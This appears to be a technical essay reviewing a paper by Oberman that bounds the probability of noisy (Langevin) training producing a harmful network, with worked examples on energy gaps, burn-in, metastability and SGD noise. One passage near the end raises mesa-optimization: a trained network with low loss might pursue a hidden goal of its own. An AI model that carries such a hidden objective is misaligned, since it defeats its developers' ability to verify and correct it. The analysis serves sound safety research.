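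Oberman defines the failure region $A$ using an alarm function $h(w)\ge 0$, such as the share of harmful answers the network gives to a fixed set of test prompts. A setting $w$ is harmful if $h(w)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The alarm is zero at the minimum of the loss $f$, and the loss is bounded below by an increasing function of the alarm, $f(w)\ge\psi(h(w))$. Every harmful setting therefore has a loss of at least $g=\psi(\tau)$, which is the energy gap.

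### The probability of harm at the end of training

After long training, the probability of harm is close to

$$p_\infty(A)=\frac{\int_A e^{-2f(w)/\sigma^2}\,dw}{\int e^{-2f(w)/\sigma^2}\,dw}.$$

Smoothness bounds the loss above by $\frac L2\|w-w_*\|^2$, so the denominator is at least the Gaussian integral $(\pi\sigma^2/L)^{d/2}$.

For the numerator, slice the failure region by loss. Let $V(v)$ be the volume of the part of $A$ where the loss is at most $v$. This is zero below the gap, and Oberman assumes that above it the volume grows no faster than a power, $V(v)\le C(v-g)^\eta$. Weighting each slice by $e^{-2v/\sigma^2}$ and adding up the slices gives the static bound:

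$$p_\infty(A)\le K\left(\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{L}\right)^{-d/2},\qquad K=C\,\Gamma(\eta+1)\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{\eta}e^{-2g/\sigma^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the standard extension of the factorial to non-integers.

Volume and the energy gap both make harm rare here. The Gibbs measure spreads over a volume of at least $(\pi\sigma^2/L)^{d/2}$, so a much smaller failure region has low probability. The gap contributes the factor $e^{-2g/\sigma^2}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 when $g=5\sigma^2$. For example, if there are 100 standard normal weights and the failure region is a box with sides of length 1, its volume is 1 and its probability is at most $(2\pi)^{-50}e^{-g}$. The first factor is about $10^{-40}$, and the gap reduces the bound further.

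When the noise is weak, so that $\pi\sigma^2<L$, the volume factor grows with $d$ instead of shrinking. Oberman has another bound for this case, which relies on the gap alone. By smoothness, any point closer to the minimum than $r_0=\sqrt{2g/L}$ has a loss below $g$, so every harmful setting is at least that far away. Strong convexity keeps the average distance from the minimum at or below $R=\sqrt{d\sigma^2/2m}$ and makes much larger distances exponentially unlikely. If $r_0$ is larger than $R$, then

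$$p_\infty(A)\le e^{-m(r_0-R)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

For 100 standard normal weights, a gap of 112.5 puts harmful settings at least 15 from the minimum, and the bound is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 4 in a million. A gap of 50 or less gives no bound.

This version works for a failure region of any shape, but it weakens as the number of parameters grows. It requires $g>\frac{L}{m}\cdot\frac{d\sigma^2}{4}$. For a quadratic loss, $d\sigma^2/4$ equals the average loss at the end of training, so every harmful setting must have a loss greater than the condition number times that average. With a condition number of 26, as in the earlier logistic regression, every harmful model would need a training loss more than 26 times the average final loss.

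### Is harm exponentially rare in the number of parameters?

Oberman's abstract describes the equilibrium probability of harm as exponentially small in $d$. This follows from the static bound only if $C$ and $\eta$ do not grow with $d$. According to a remark after the theorem, two kinds of region meet this condition: those defined by a bounded number of parameters, and those that cover a fixed fraction of the directions on the shell. A direct calculation, not in the paper, shows that neither kind does.

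Take standard normal weights again ($m=L=1$, $\sigma^2=2$) and call a setting harmful if its first weight exceeds 3. The minimum is safe and the energy gap is 4.5, so all the assumptions about the loss hold. The probability of harm is 0.135% no matter how many other weights there are, because they have no effect on the first one. If $C$ and $\eta$ were constant, the static bound would fall by a factor of about $10^{40}$ for every 100 weights added.

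A fixed fraction of directions is no better. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so a cone that contains 1% of directions always has probability 1%.

| Failure region | $d=2$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight above 3 | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| Cone with 1% of all directions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Every weight between 0.5 and 1.5 | 5.8% | $7\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-62}$ |

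The remark gets the volume wrong. The cone contains 1% of a $d$-dimensional ball at every loss level, so $V(v)$ grows like $v^{d/2}$ and $\eta$ has to be $d/2$. With the correct constants, $K$ contains a factor $(\pi\sigma^2/m)^{d/2}$, and the bound becomes 1% times $(L/m)^{d/2}$. When $L=m$, the exponential factors cancel and leave 1%, the true value. When $L>m$, the bound grows with $d$. Oberman says that $C$ can depend on $d$ and that its growth must then be counted. In his later analysis of the cone-shaped case, he bounds the probability by the fraction of directions the cone covers, which he treats as a separate quantity that may or may not be small.

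The exponential rate $\frac12\log(\pi\sigma^2/L)$ also depends on the units of the parameters. If we write every weight in thousandths, $L$ falls by a factor of a million, while rescaling time can keep $\sigma^2$ the same. The rate then rises by 6.9 per parameter, although the network is unchanged. The volume constant $C$ rises by a factor of $1000^d$ and cancels this gain, so $C$ cannot be independent of $d$ in both sets of units.

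The static bound is correct, but it gives exponential rarity only for regions like the box in the last row of the table. A network must have to meet several roughly independent conditions to be harmful, each unlikely under the Gibbs measure, and the number of conditions must grow with the size of the network. If a few directions in parameter space determine whether a network is harmful, adding parameters does not make harm rarer.

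### The bound during training

Let $p_t(A)$ be the probability that the run is in the failure region at time $t$. For every region and every time, Oberman proves that

$$p_t(A)\ \le\ p_\infty(A)+\sqrt{\chi_0^2\;p_\infty(A)}\;e^{-mt}.$$

Here $\chi_0^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the starting distribution and the Gibbs measure. It is zero if the two agree and large if training often starts where the Gibbs measure has little probability. The proof has four steps.

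1. Follow the ratio $u_t=p_t/p_\infty$, which is 1 everywhere at equilibrium. The divergence $\chi_t^2=\int(u_t-1)^2\,p_\infty\,dw$ measures how uneven it still is.
2. Noise smooths the ratio out. A calculation from the Langevin equation gives $\frac{d}{dt}\chi_t^2=-\sigma^2\int\|\nabla u_t\|^2\,p_\infty\,dw$, so the divergence falls fast whenever the ratio has steep slopes.
3. Strong convexity implies a Poincaré inequality, $\chi_t^2\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2m}\int\|\nabla u_t\|^2\,p_\infty\,dw$. An uneven ratio must therefore have steep slopes somewhere that the Gibbs measure gives weight to. With step 2, this yields $\chi_t^2\le\chi_0^2\,e^{-2mt}$.
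4. The error for the region is $p_t(A)-p_\infty(A)=\int_A(u_t-1)\,p_\infty\,dw$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most $\sqrt{\chi_t^2\,p_\infty(A)}$.

The first three steps are classical. Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev*, note that Langevin dynamics converges exponentially fast whenever its Gibbs measure satisfies a Poincaré inequality, so this theorem does not strictly need strong convexity. The fourth step turns convergence of the whole distribution into a bound for one region. Oberman has $p_\infty(A)(1-p_\infty(A))$ under the root and credits this refinement with making the bound informative for rare regions, but for those regions it is almost equal to the expression used here.

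Suppose $m=1$, the equilibrium probability of harm is $10^{-9}$ and $\chi_0^2$ is a million. The bound then falls as follows.

| Time | Upper limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1.4 in a million |
| 17.3 | 2 in a billion |
| Very long | 1 in a billion |

The burn-in time is the time after which the bound is at most twice the equilibrium probability:

$$t_{\text{burn-in}}=\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\chi_0^2}{p_\infty(A)}.$$

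In the example, the time is $\frac12\log 10^{15}\approx17.3$ in units of $1/m$. A gradient step of size $1/L$ advances time by $1/L$, so the number of steps is about 17.3 times the condition number $L/m$. That is 450 steps for a condition number of 26, and over 17 million for a condition number of a million, the rough figure for Meterez and colleagues' language model.

A million is also a modest value for $\chi_0^2$, which typically grows exponentially with $d$. If each weight of a quadratic loss starts with half its equilibrium variance, then $\chi_0^2=(4/3)^{d/2}-1$, which is 1.8 million for 100 weights. For a billion weights, the burn-in time is about 72 million units of $1/m$, almost all of it due to the initial mismatch. For much of that period the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

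The theorem also bounds the probability of harm at one fixed moment, which is smaller than the probability that a run is ever harmful. A Langevin run that never stops eventually enters any region with positive equilibrium probability and non-empty interior. For a finite number of checkpoints, one can add up the bounds. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on optimization under extreme risks, uses this method to bound the chance that an entire run stays safe. If each of 46,000 steps has a bound of 2 in a billion, the probability of harm at any step in the run is at most about 1 in 11,000.

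### Transient swelling

The weak early bound can reflect a real danger. For example, suppose training on $f(w)=w^2/2$ with $\sigma^2=2$ starts at exactly $w=10$, and the failure region is the interval from 4 to 6. At time $t$ the parameter has a normal distribution with mean $10e^{-t}$ and variance $1-e^{-2t}$, so we can compute the probability of harm from normal distribution tables.

| Time | Probability of harm |
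|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.69 | 75% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.02% |
| Very long | 0.003% |

At time $\log2\approx0.69$, the mean is 5, in the middle of the failure region. The probability of harm is then about 24,000 times its equilibrium value, although the loss is as well conditioned as possible and both the starting point and the minimum are safe. Oberman calls this transient swelling. It happens because the failure region lies between the starting point and the minimum, and faster convergence would only make the run pass through it sooner. Adding more weights would not help if harm still depended only on the first weight.

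The bound is valid here but loose. Since the run starts from a single point, $\chi_0^2$ is infinite at time 0. In this example the noise makes it finite immediately, so the theorem applies from a later time. Applied from time 0.69, it guarantees that the probability is at most twice its equilibrium value after time 15.9. The probability is actually already that low at time 4.1.

Oberman also shows that swelling can be exponential in $d$. Let all $d$ weights start from a normal distribution around the minimum with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let the failure region be part of a thin shell of radius $B$. Under the isotropic quadratic loss (equal curvature in all directions), training changes only the variance of the weights. The shell's probability is highest when that variance equals $B^2/d$. With $u=B^2/(d\sigma_0^2)$, the peak exceeds the starting probability by the factor

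$$\exp\left(\frac d2\,(u-1-\log u)\right).$$

For $d=100$ and $u=2$, this is about 4.6 million. The formula applies only if the variance passes through the matching value, which here is twice the starting variance. If the equilibrium variance is four times the starting variance, for example, the probability first rises by a factor of 4.6 million and then falls to about 300 times its starting value. On the equilibrium shell, the matching variance is the final one, so the probability rises towards its final value without overshooting it.

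The probability can stay small even when the factor is huge. In this example the distribution stays evenly spread over all directions, so a region that covers a billionth of the directions never has a probability above one in a billion. That protection is fragile, because if the curvature differs between directions, Oberman's limit grows by a factor of up to $(L/m)^{d/2}$, even with a well-chosen starting variance. For a condition number $L/m$ of just 1.1, the maximum factor is about 117 for 100 weights and $5\times10^{20}$ for 1,000.

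### A ceiling that holds at every moment

One way to rule out large swelling is to start close to equilibrium. Suppose the starting density is nowhere more than $M$ times the Gibbs density. Then at every time

$$p_t(A)\le M\,p_\infty(A).$$

The proof is short and does not use convexity. Langevin dynamics leaves the Gibbs density $p_\infty$ unchanged, acts linearly on densities, and keeps nonnegative functions nonnegative. So if $p_0\le Mp_\infty$ everywhere, then $p_t\le Mp_\infty$ everywhere at all later times $t$.

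With $M=1{,}000$ and an equilibrium probability of $10^{-9}$, the probability of harm never exceeds one in a million. For the same start and $m=1$, the ceiling is the tighter bound for the first 6.9 units of time, and the relaxation bound is tighter after that.

In high dimensions, $M$ is usually very large. If 100 weights of a quadratic loss start with half their equilibrium variance, $M=2^{50}\approx10^{15}$, so a ceiling based on $p_\infty(A)=10^{-9}$ is useless. *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling* (2021) gives the bound $M\le\kappa^{d/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number, for a common Gaussian start centred on the minimum, which it calls "exponentially-warm". $M$ is infinite for a run that starts from one known set of weights, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

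A related bound refers to the probability of harm at the start, which is easier to estimate because one can sample fresh networks. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, study Langevin training of deep networks that start from a Gaussian distribution, with a weight penalty matched to that distribution. Their inequality limits the average of any non-negative quantity at any time, without assuming convexity. They use it to control the tangent kernel, but it also applies to a failure region. If the unpenalized loss of a fresh network is never above $\ell$, one version of it gives

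$$p_t(A)\le e^{\ell/\sigma^2}\sqrt{p_0(A)}.$$

With $\ell=5\sigma^2$ and one in a trillion networks harmful at the start, the probability of harm stays below 0.015% throughout training. With $\ell=20\sigma^2$ the bound is above 1, so it is useful only when training is very noisy. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky et al., 2025) gives a similar bound on the gap between training and test error. That bound holds at any time and does not depend on the number of parameters, but it also weakens as the noise decreases.

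### Regions that relax faster

The rate $m$ in the relaxation bound is a worst case over all failure regions. For a quadratic loss with curvature $m$ in every direction, a shift of the whole distribution away from the minimum decays like $e^{-mt}$, while a change in its width decays like $e^{-2mt}$. The slower-decaying shift does not affect the probability of some regions. For example, if a setting is harmful when its first weight is above 3 or below $-3$, a small shift adds as much probability on one side as it removes on the other.

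Oberman defines the local relaxation rate $\lambda_A$ of a region as the rate of the slowest effect that changes its probability, and proves that the relaxation bound holds with $\lambda_A$ in place of $m$. For any region that is symmetric about the minimum of this quadratic loss, $\lambda_A$ is at least $2m$, which reduces the burn-in time in the example from 17.3 to at most 8.6. He works through three shapes of region in detail.

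- *A ball around the minimum.* Its rate is exactly $2m$ if its radius is smaller than that of the shell. It has little probability at equilibrium because it has little volume. But it cannot be a failure region in this theory, because it contains the minimum, which is safe by assumption. The symmetric region with two harmful sides does fit.
- *A ball far outside the shell.* A shift does affect it, so strictly its rate is $m$. The effect is so small, however, that its probability relaxes at nearly $2m$ for a long time. In one dimension, the interval from 6 to 10 has an equilibrium probability of about $10^{-9}$, and with $\chi_0^2$ at a million its burn-in time is about 9.5 instead of 17.3.
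- *A slice of the shell.* Here the rate is $m$ and the shape gives no improvement. Probability can flow along the shell into the slice without crossing any barrier.

A faster rate shortens the dangerous period but does not remove it. If the starting distribution is concentrated on the far side of a distant ball, training can still carry the parameters through the ball. The limit that holds at every time comes from the ceiling alone, which applies to a region of any shape, although the abstract attributes the limit to the local rate and the ceiling together. Finding $\lambda_A$ is also difficult. Oberman calculates it for particular families of regions under a quadratic loss but has no general way to determine it from a region's shape.

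### Limitations

Oberman treats continuous time and equal noise in all directions as idealizations, and real training has neither. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise in stochastic gradient descent depends on the current parameters and is much stronger in some directions than in others. Experiments also suggest that very large jumps are often more common than under a normal distribution. These differences undermine the static bound in particular. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the Gibbs measure is the limit of training if the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions and the loss has no flat directions at its critical points. Otherwise the weights may keep circulating around a critical point or get stuck along a flat direction, and a region that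 is rare under the Gibbs measure could be common among trained networks.

A finite step size can also change the outcome. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* considers a one-parameter loss whose curvature varies randomly from batch to batch. With an average curvature of 1, a curvature variance of 3.5 and a step size of 0.5, the Langevin model predicts that the parameter's variance settles at a finite value. In the actual algorithm, the variance grows by 12.5% per step in the long run. The Langevin approximation omits a term of the same order as the noise it keeps. The paper also finds that the variance in nearly flat directions keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so these directions do not reach equilibrium during a real run.

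Part of the proof carries over to finite steps. The conversion from divergence to the probability of one region works for any distribution, so Oberman can combine it with existing convergence results for Langevin Monte Carlo, the discrete algorithm with explicitly added Gaussian noise. The resulting bound has an extra error that vanishes only as the step size goes to zero. The ceiling no longer holds, because the algorithm does not exactly preserve the Gibbs measure. A variant that accepts or rejects each proposed step does preserve it, so the ceiling holds there, but developers do not normally train language models with this variant.

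Harmful networks with a low loss violate the energy gap, and Oberman leaves them to the guardrail in the safety case by Bengio and colleagues. He also claims that the Langevin model rules out mesa-optimization "by construction", meaning that training cannot produce a network that pursues a goal of its own. He argues that the motion of the parameters depends only on the loss, the noise and the starting point, so no hidden objective can steer it. This shows that the training process has no hidden aim, but the network it produces may still have one. If such a network has a low loss, the Gibbs measure gives its parameters as high a density as those of a harmless network with the same loss.

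Strong convexity is easier to relax in the trajectory bound, which needs only a Poincaré inequality, than in the small-noise bound, where it keeps the parameters near a single minimum. The volume bound requires only smoothness and a limit on the volume of the failure region. But it bounds the Gibbs measure, so for a non-convex loss it applies to a training run only if the run has had time to approach equilibrium.

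## What happens to that bound on a non-convex loss

As Oberman remarks, the trajectory bound holds for any loss whose Gibbs measure satisfies a Poincaré inequality. For every function $g$ of the parameters, the inequality requires

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda_P}\int\|\nabla g\|^2\,p_\infty\,dw,$$

where the variance is under the Gibbs measure. The largest $\lambda_P$ that works is the spectral gap, and it replaces $m$ everywhere in the bound, including the burn-in time. Strong convexity guarantees $\lambda_P\ge m$.

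Many non-convex losses have a positive spectral gap, but it can be tiny. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, and let $g$ be 0 in one valley and 1 in the other. The variance of $g$ is then about $\frac14$, but $g$ changes only on the ridge between the valleys, where the Gibbs measure has almost no weight, so the integral on the right is close to zero. The inequality can hold only if $\lambda_P$ is close to zero too.

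### The Holley-Stroock guarantee

The simplest way to get an explicit $\lambda_P$ is to write the loss as $f=f_0+b$, where $f_0$ is strongly convex with constant $m$ and $b$ is a bounded, possibly non-convex remainder. If $h$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $b$, a lemma by Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock gives

$$\lambda_P\ \ge\ m\,e^{-2h/\sigma^2}.$$

With $h=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.05$, the guaranteed rate is $me^{-20}$, or about two billionths of $m$. At this rate, the guaranteed burn-in in the earlier example rises from 17.3 to about 8 billion time units.

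The remainder $b$ can also raise the equilibrium probability of any region by a factor of up to $e^{2h/\sigma^2}$, which is 485 million here. If the only available bound comes from the strongly convex part, a bound of one in a billion on the final probability of harm weakens to 49%.

These guarantees can be far too pessimistic. For example, if 100 weights do not interact and each has its own non-convex bump of height 0.5, the heights add up to $h=50$, so the lemma multiplies the rate by $e^{-2000}$. But because the weights evolve independently, the whole system relaxes as fast as its slowest weight, and the true factor is no worse than $e^{-20}$. The weights of a real network do interact, and nobody has a comparable argument for them.

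Oberman also mentions losses that are strongly convex only outside some bounded region. For these losses, an argument about how quickly runs return from far away proves that $\lambda_P$ is positive. This guarantees eventual convergence, but because the size of $\lambda_P$ is unknown, a developer cannot tell when the harm bound takes effect.

### Two time scales

*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (Menz and Schlichting, 2014) gives a new proof of the Eyring-Kramers formula, which estimates the spectral gap, and so how slow training is, when the noise is weak. The estimate depends mainly on the height of the barrier between valleys, with a prefactor determined by the curvatures at the minima and at the saddle point.

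We can apply the formula to the two-weight network with weight decay, which has two minima and a barrier of 0.405. This loss fails the theorem's conditions on very large weights, and also those of Holley and Stroock. Changing the loss far from the origin, where the Gibbs measure puts almost no probability, fixes this with little effect on barrier crossings. At $\sigma^2=0.05$ the exponential factor is $e^{16.2}$, or about 11 million. With the prefactor included, the relaxation time $1/\lambda_P$ is about 63 million.

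| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Time to settle within one valley | Time to equilibrate between valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 5 | About 19,000 |
| 0.05 | About 5 | About 63 million |
| 0.025 | About 5 | About 680 trillion |

So the exponential slowdown in the Holley-Stroock guarantee can be real. A run quickly settles into one valley, looks as if it has reached equilibrium, and stays there for an exponentially long time, which physicists call metastability. Menz and Schlichting's proof separates the two time scales by splitting the variance of any function into the variance within each valley and the differences between the valleys' averages. They prove that relaxation within a valley stays fast as the noise weakens, so the slowness comes from the second part.

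The equilibrium probability can therefore be irrelevant to a harm bound. Suppose a loss has a safe valley with a minimum of 0 and an equally wide harmful valley with a minimum of 0.5, and a run has to climb 0.4 to leave the harmful one. With $\sigma^2=0.05$, the harmful valley has an equilibrium probability of about 2 in a billion. If the curvatures at the bottom and at the barrier are about 1, escaping it takes 56 million time units on average. So if half of all runs start there, 49% of all runs are still in the harmful valley after a million units.

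The energy gap and the trajectory bound both hold in this example. The bound guarantees a probability of harm near the equilibrium value only after about a billion time units, which is roughly how long the probability takes to get there. The ceiling $p_t(A)\le M\,p_\infty(A)$ also holds, but half of the runs start in a region whose equilibrium probability is 2 in a billion, so $M$ is at least 240 million.

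### Strong convexity as a model of one valley

Metastability can also help. A run that starts in a safe valley will probably stay there for any realistic length of training, so harmful valleys elsewhere matter little. This is the argument for Oberman's reading of strong convexity as a model of fine-tuning or late training within one valley.

Turning this reading into a proof takes an extra term. Let $B$ be a region around the starting point, and suppose some strongly convex loss $\tilde f$ agrees with the real loss $f$ inside $B$. Start one run on each loss from the same point with the same noise. The two runs are identical until they leave $B$, so

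$$P(\text{harm at time } t)\ \le\ P(\text{harm at time } t \text{ under } \tilde f)\ +\ P(\text{the run leaves } B \text{ by time } t).$$

Oberman's theorem bounds the first term, but the second needs a separate proof and can easily be larger. In the two-weight network at $\sigma^2=0.05$, crossing to the other valley takes 126 million time units on average, while a run of 46,000 steps of size 0.5 lasts 23,000. The chance of a crossing during training is therefore about 1 in 5,500. If the other valley were harmful, a first term of one in a billion would add almost nothing to the total risk. Reducing the crossing risk to one in a billion as well would require a barrier of about 0.71 instead of 0.405.

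The two-weight loss is strongly convex only near the bottom of its valley. The curvature in one direction turns negative once the loss rises just 0.02 above the bottom, and at $\sigma^2=0.05$ random fluctuations take the run past that point roughly a tenth of the time. So no strongly convex $\tilde f$ can agree with the real loss on the whole region the run visits.

Menz and Schlichting's result for a single valley avoids this problem because it gives a Poincaré inequality for the Gibbs measure restricted to the valley without requiring the loss to be convex there. However, they assume that every minimum is an isolated point with positive curvature in all directions, which excludes the curved surfaces of minima that large networks generally have.

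Fine-tuning changes the training data and hence the loss, so starting weights near a minimum of the old loss may be on a slope, or even a ridge, of the new one. A developer would need to show that the starting point lies well inside a valley of the fine-tuning loss and that this valley's minimum is safe. Chen and colleagues found level stretches in benchmark scores, which make this plausible for mild fine-tuning, but their plots along straight lines do not limit the probability that a noisy run leaves the valley.

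### Log-Sobolev inequalities and the cost of many parameters

Even on a strongly convex loss, a billion weights that started with half their equilibrium variance needed a burn-in of 72 million units of $1/m$, because the chi-squared divergence was exponentially large. A stronger inequality removes most of this burn-in.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_t=\int p_t\log(p_t/p_\infty)\,dw$ is another measure of how far training is from equilibrium. With $u=p/p_\infty$, a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\lambda_{LS}$ requires

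$$\int p\,\log\frac{p}{p_\infty}\,dw\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda_{LS}}\int\frac{\|\nabla u\|^2}{u}\,p_\infty\,dw$$

for every distribution $p$, and it implies that $D_t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_{LS}t}$. It also implies the Poincaré inequality with the same constant. Strong convexity gives $\lambda_{LS}\ge m$.

To get a harm bound from this, sort all parameter settings into two classes, harmful and harmless. Sorting cannot increase the KL divergence. A short calculation then shows that $p_t(A)$ is at most twice $p_\infty(A)$ once $D_t$ has fallen below $0.386\,p_\infty(A)$, which happens after at most

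$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_{LS}}\log\frac{D_0}{0.386\,p_\infty(A)}.$$

The starting divergence $D_0$ typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not exponentially. For the same billion weights it is about 97 million, so with an equilibrium probability of harm of $10^{-9}$, the burn-in is 20 units of $1/m$ instead of 72 million. This argument relies only on standard facts, but it is not in Oberman's paper, which uses the chi-squared divergence throughout.

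On a non-convex loss with two valleys, according to Menz and Schlichting, the log-Sobolev constant agrees with the spectral gap when the valleys have the same depth and curvature. When the depths differ, it can be smaller than the spectral gap by a factor that grows as the noise weakens. For the harmful valley with a minimum of 0.5, that factor is at most about ten. Using the log-Sobolev constant is still worthwhile because it removes an exponential dependence on the number of parameters, although the exponential dependence on the barrier remains.

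### When non-convexity is harmless

Some non-convex losses have no barriers. *The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant* (2024) shows that, as the noise goes to zero, the PL constant alone determines the suitably rescaled log-Sobolev constant. Training on a non-convex loss can therefore still equilibrate at a rate that does not collapse as the noise weakens, if the loss satisfies the PL condition everywhere and has a single minimum.

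The single minimum matters because noisy training takes longer to settle when the minima fill an interval, as they do from $-1$ to $1$ in the loss of Karimi and colleagues. Training then also has to spread out evenly over the interval, and only the noise can move it there. The time this takes grows like $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma^2=0.0005$ it is roughly 1,600 time units, which is slow but feasible. Crossing a barrier of 0.405 at that noise level would take about $e^{1620}$ units.

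The convergence rate depends heavily on whether low-loss networks form one connected valley or many separate ones. *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* (2025) studies losses that satisfy a PL-type condition only locally. It first proves the Poincaré inequality on a limited region, then extends it to the whole space with an argument that controls the loss elsewhere.

However, a connected valley is not necessarily good for safety. If it contains both safe and harmful networks, the noise can carry a training run from one to the other without crossing a barrier. Fast convergence then helps only if the harmful part of the valley has little equilibrium probability.

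### Convergence theorems for non-convex training

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse an algorithm that estimates gradients from random batches and adds Gaussian noise at every step. They do not assume convexity. Instead, they require the loss to be smooth and dissipative, which means that far from the origin the gradient pushes the parameters back:

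$$\langle w,\nabla f(w)\rangle\ \ge\ m'\|w\|^2-c$$

for some constants $m'>0$ and $c\ge0$. Weight decay ensures this if the slope of the unpenalized loss is bounded. Inside a ball around the origin, the loss may have any number of minima.

The theorem bounds how far the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable value. If every harmful setting has a loss at least some gap $g$ above that value, then by Markov's inequality the probability of harm is at most the expected excess divided by $g$. An expected excess of 0.01 and a gap of 0.5 give a bound of 2%. With the same gap, a bound of one in a billion would require an expected excess of $5\times10^{-10}$.

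The number of steps in the theorem is proportional to the inverse of the spectral gap. Raginsky and colleagues estimate that this inverse is exponential in $\beta+d$, where $\beta=2/\sigma^2$, and call the estimate very conservative. They think the dependence on $d$ can be avoided for suitable losses, but not the dependence on $\beta$ if the loss has several separate minima.

That is a serious problem for large networks, because low loss requires weak noise. Near a quadratic minimum the average excess loss is $d\sigma^2/4$, so a model with 150 million parameters stays within 0.1 of its minimum loss only if $\sigma^2$ is below about $2.7\times10^{-9}$. At that noise level, a barrier of 0.405 slows equilibration by a factor of about $e^{300{,}000{,}000}$. Noise strong enough to make crossings feasible would raise the loss so much that the model would be useless.

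Raginsky and colleagues suggest training on a smoothed version of the loss, for which the bound on the inverse gap no longer contains $d$ explicitly. It contains the factor $e^{4\beta\gamma R^2}$, where $\gamma$ controls the smoothing and $R$ is the radius of the ball that contains the original parameters. But $R$ depends on the number of parameters. A hundred million weights of typical size 0.01 form a vector of length 100, and with $R=100$, $\beta=40$ and $\gamma=0.1$ the factor is $e^{160{,}000}$.

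Other results bound the hitting time, which is how long a run takes to first reach a target region. Yuchen Zhang, Percy Liang and Moses Charikar bounded it in 2017 for approximate stationary points, where the gradient is nearly zero. Oberman explains that their analysis uses the geometry of a good region to show that training enters it, whereas a harm bound has to show that training avoids a bad region.

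### Where stochastic gradient descent spends its time

Ordinary training adds no Gaussian noise, so its only noise comes from the random batches. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, study this algorithm with a fixed step size $\alpha$. They show that for small $\alpha$ the long-run probability of finding the parameters near a connected set $i$ of stationary points is approximately proportional to

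$$e^{-E_i/\alpha}.$$

The energy $E_i$ depends on both the loss and the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance $s^2$ everywhere and in all directions, then $E_i=2f_i/s^2$, where $f_i$ is the loss at these points. This matches the Gibbs measure of the Langevin model with $\sigma^2=\alpha s^2$. The lowest loss is then the most likely outcome.

With other kinds of noise, training can be more likely to end at a higher loss. Suppose valley A has a minimum loss of 0, valley B has a minimum loss of 0.2, and the ridge between them has a loss of 1. Let the effective noise $\sigma^2$ be 0.1 in A and 0.05 in B. The exponent for leaving A is $2\times1/0.1=20$, and for leaving B it is $2\times0.8/0.05=32$. In the long run, training spends about $e^{12}\approx160{,}000$ times as long in B as in A. If B is the harmful valley, nearly every run ends up harmful even though the energy gap holds.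 A harm bound for ordinary training therefore needs assumptions about the noise in harmful regions as well as their loss.

The theorem requires noise in every direction. Batches drawn from $n$ training examples can produce noise in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so a network with more parameters than examples does not meet this condition. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is a typical case. In the remaining directions, the parameters move without noise, and their long-run distribution may depend on their starting values.

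*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long the algorithm takes to reach the lowest minimum. The expected number of steps grows like $e^{E/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $E$ is an energy that depends on the starting point. Halving the step size squares this factor, so a factor of 10 million becomes 100 trillion.

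They illustrate the result with a two-parameter loss that has three minima in a row, and start training near the middle one. Some runs first move away from the lowest minimum into a deeper valley on the other side, and take so long to return that they dominate the average time. The average therefore doesn't depend only on the barrier between the middle minimum and the lowest. In 500 runs for each step size, the measured times formed two groups, which correspond roughly to the direct and indirect routes. The average grew exponentially with $1/\alpha$, as the theory predicts.

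If a developer stopped training after a fixed number of steps, some of the wandering runs would be in the far valley. Bounding harm at that point requires the probability that a run has entered the valley, which an average arrival time does not provide.

### Very wide networks that are convex in a different variable

Mean-field Langevin dynamics avoids the barriers between copies of a network by changing what counts as the variable. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, whose output is the average of the units' contributions. If $N$ is very large, the list of units is well described by a probability distribution $\rho$ over the weights of a single unit, and the output is

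$$\int a\,\sigma_{\mathrm{act}}(u^\top x)\,d\rho(a,u),$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the unit's non-linear function. Reordering the units leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so all $N!$ copies of a network become a single point. The output is also linear in $\rho$. Mixing two distributions half and half averages the outputs of the two networks, and a loss that is convex in the output, such as the squared error, is therefore convex in $\rho$.

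When each unit is trained by noisy gradient descent with weight decay, the noise adds an entropy term to the objective in the limit of infinitely many units. This term favours spread-out distributions, and the full objective then has a single minimizer $\rho_*$. In 2022, Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki, and independently Lénaïc Chizat, proved that training converges to $\rho_*$ exponentially fast if a certain family of distributions over single units satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality.

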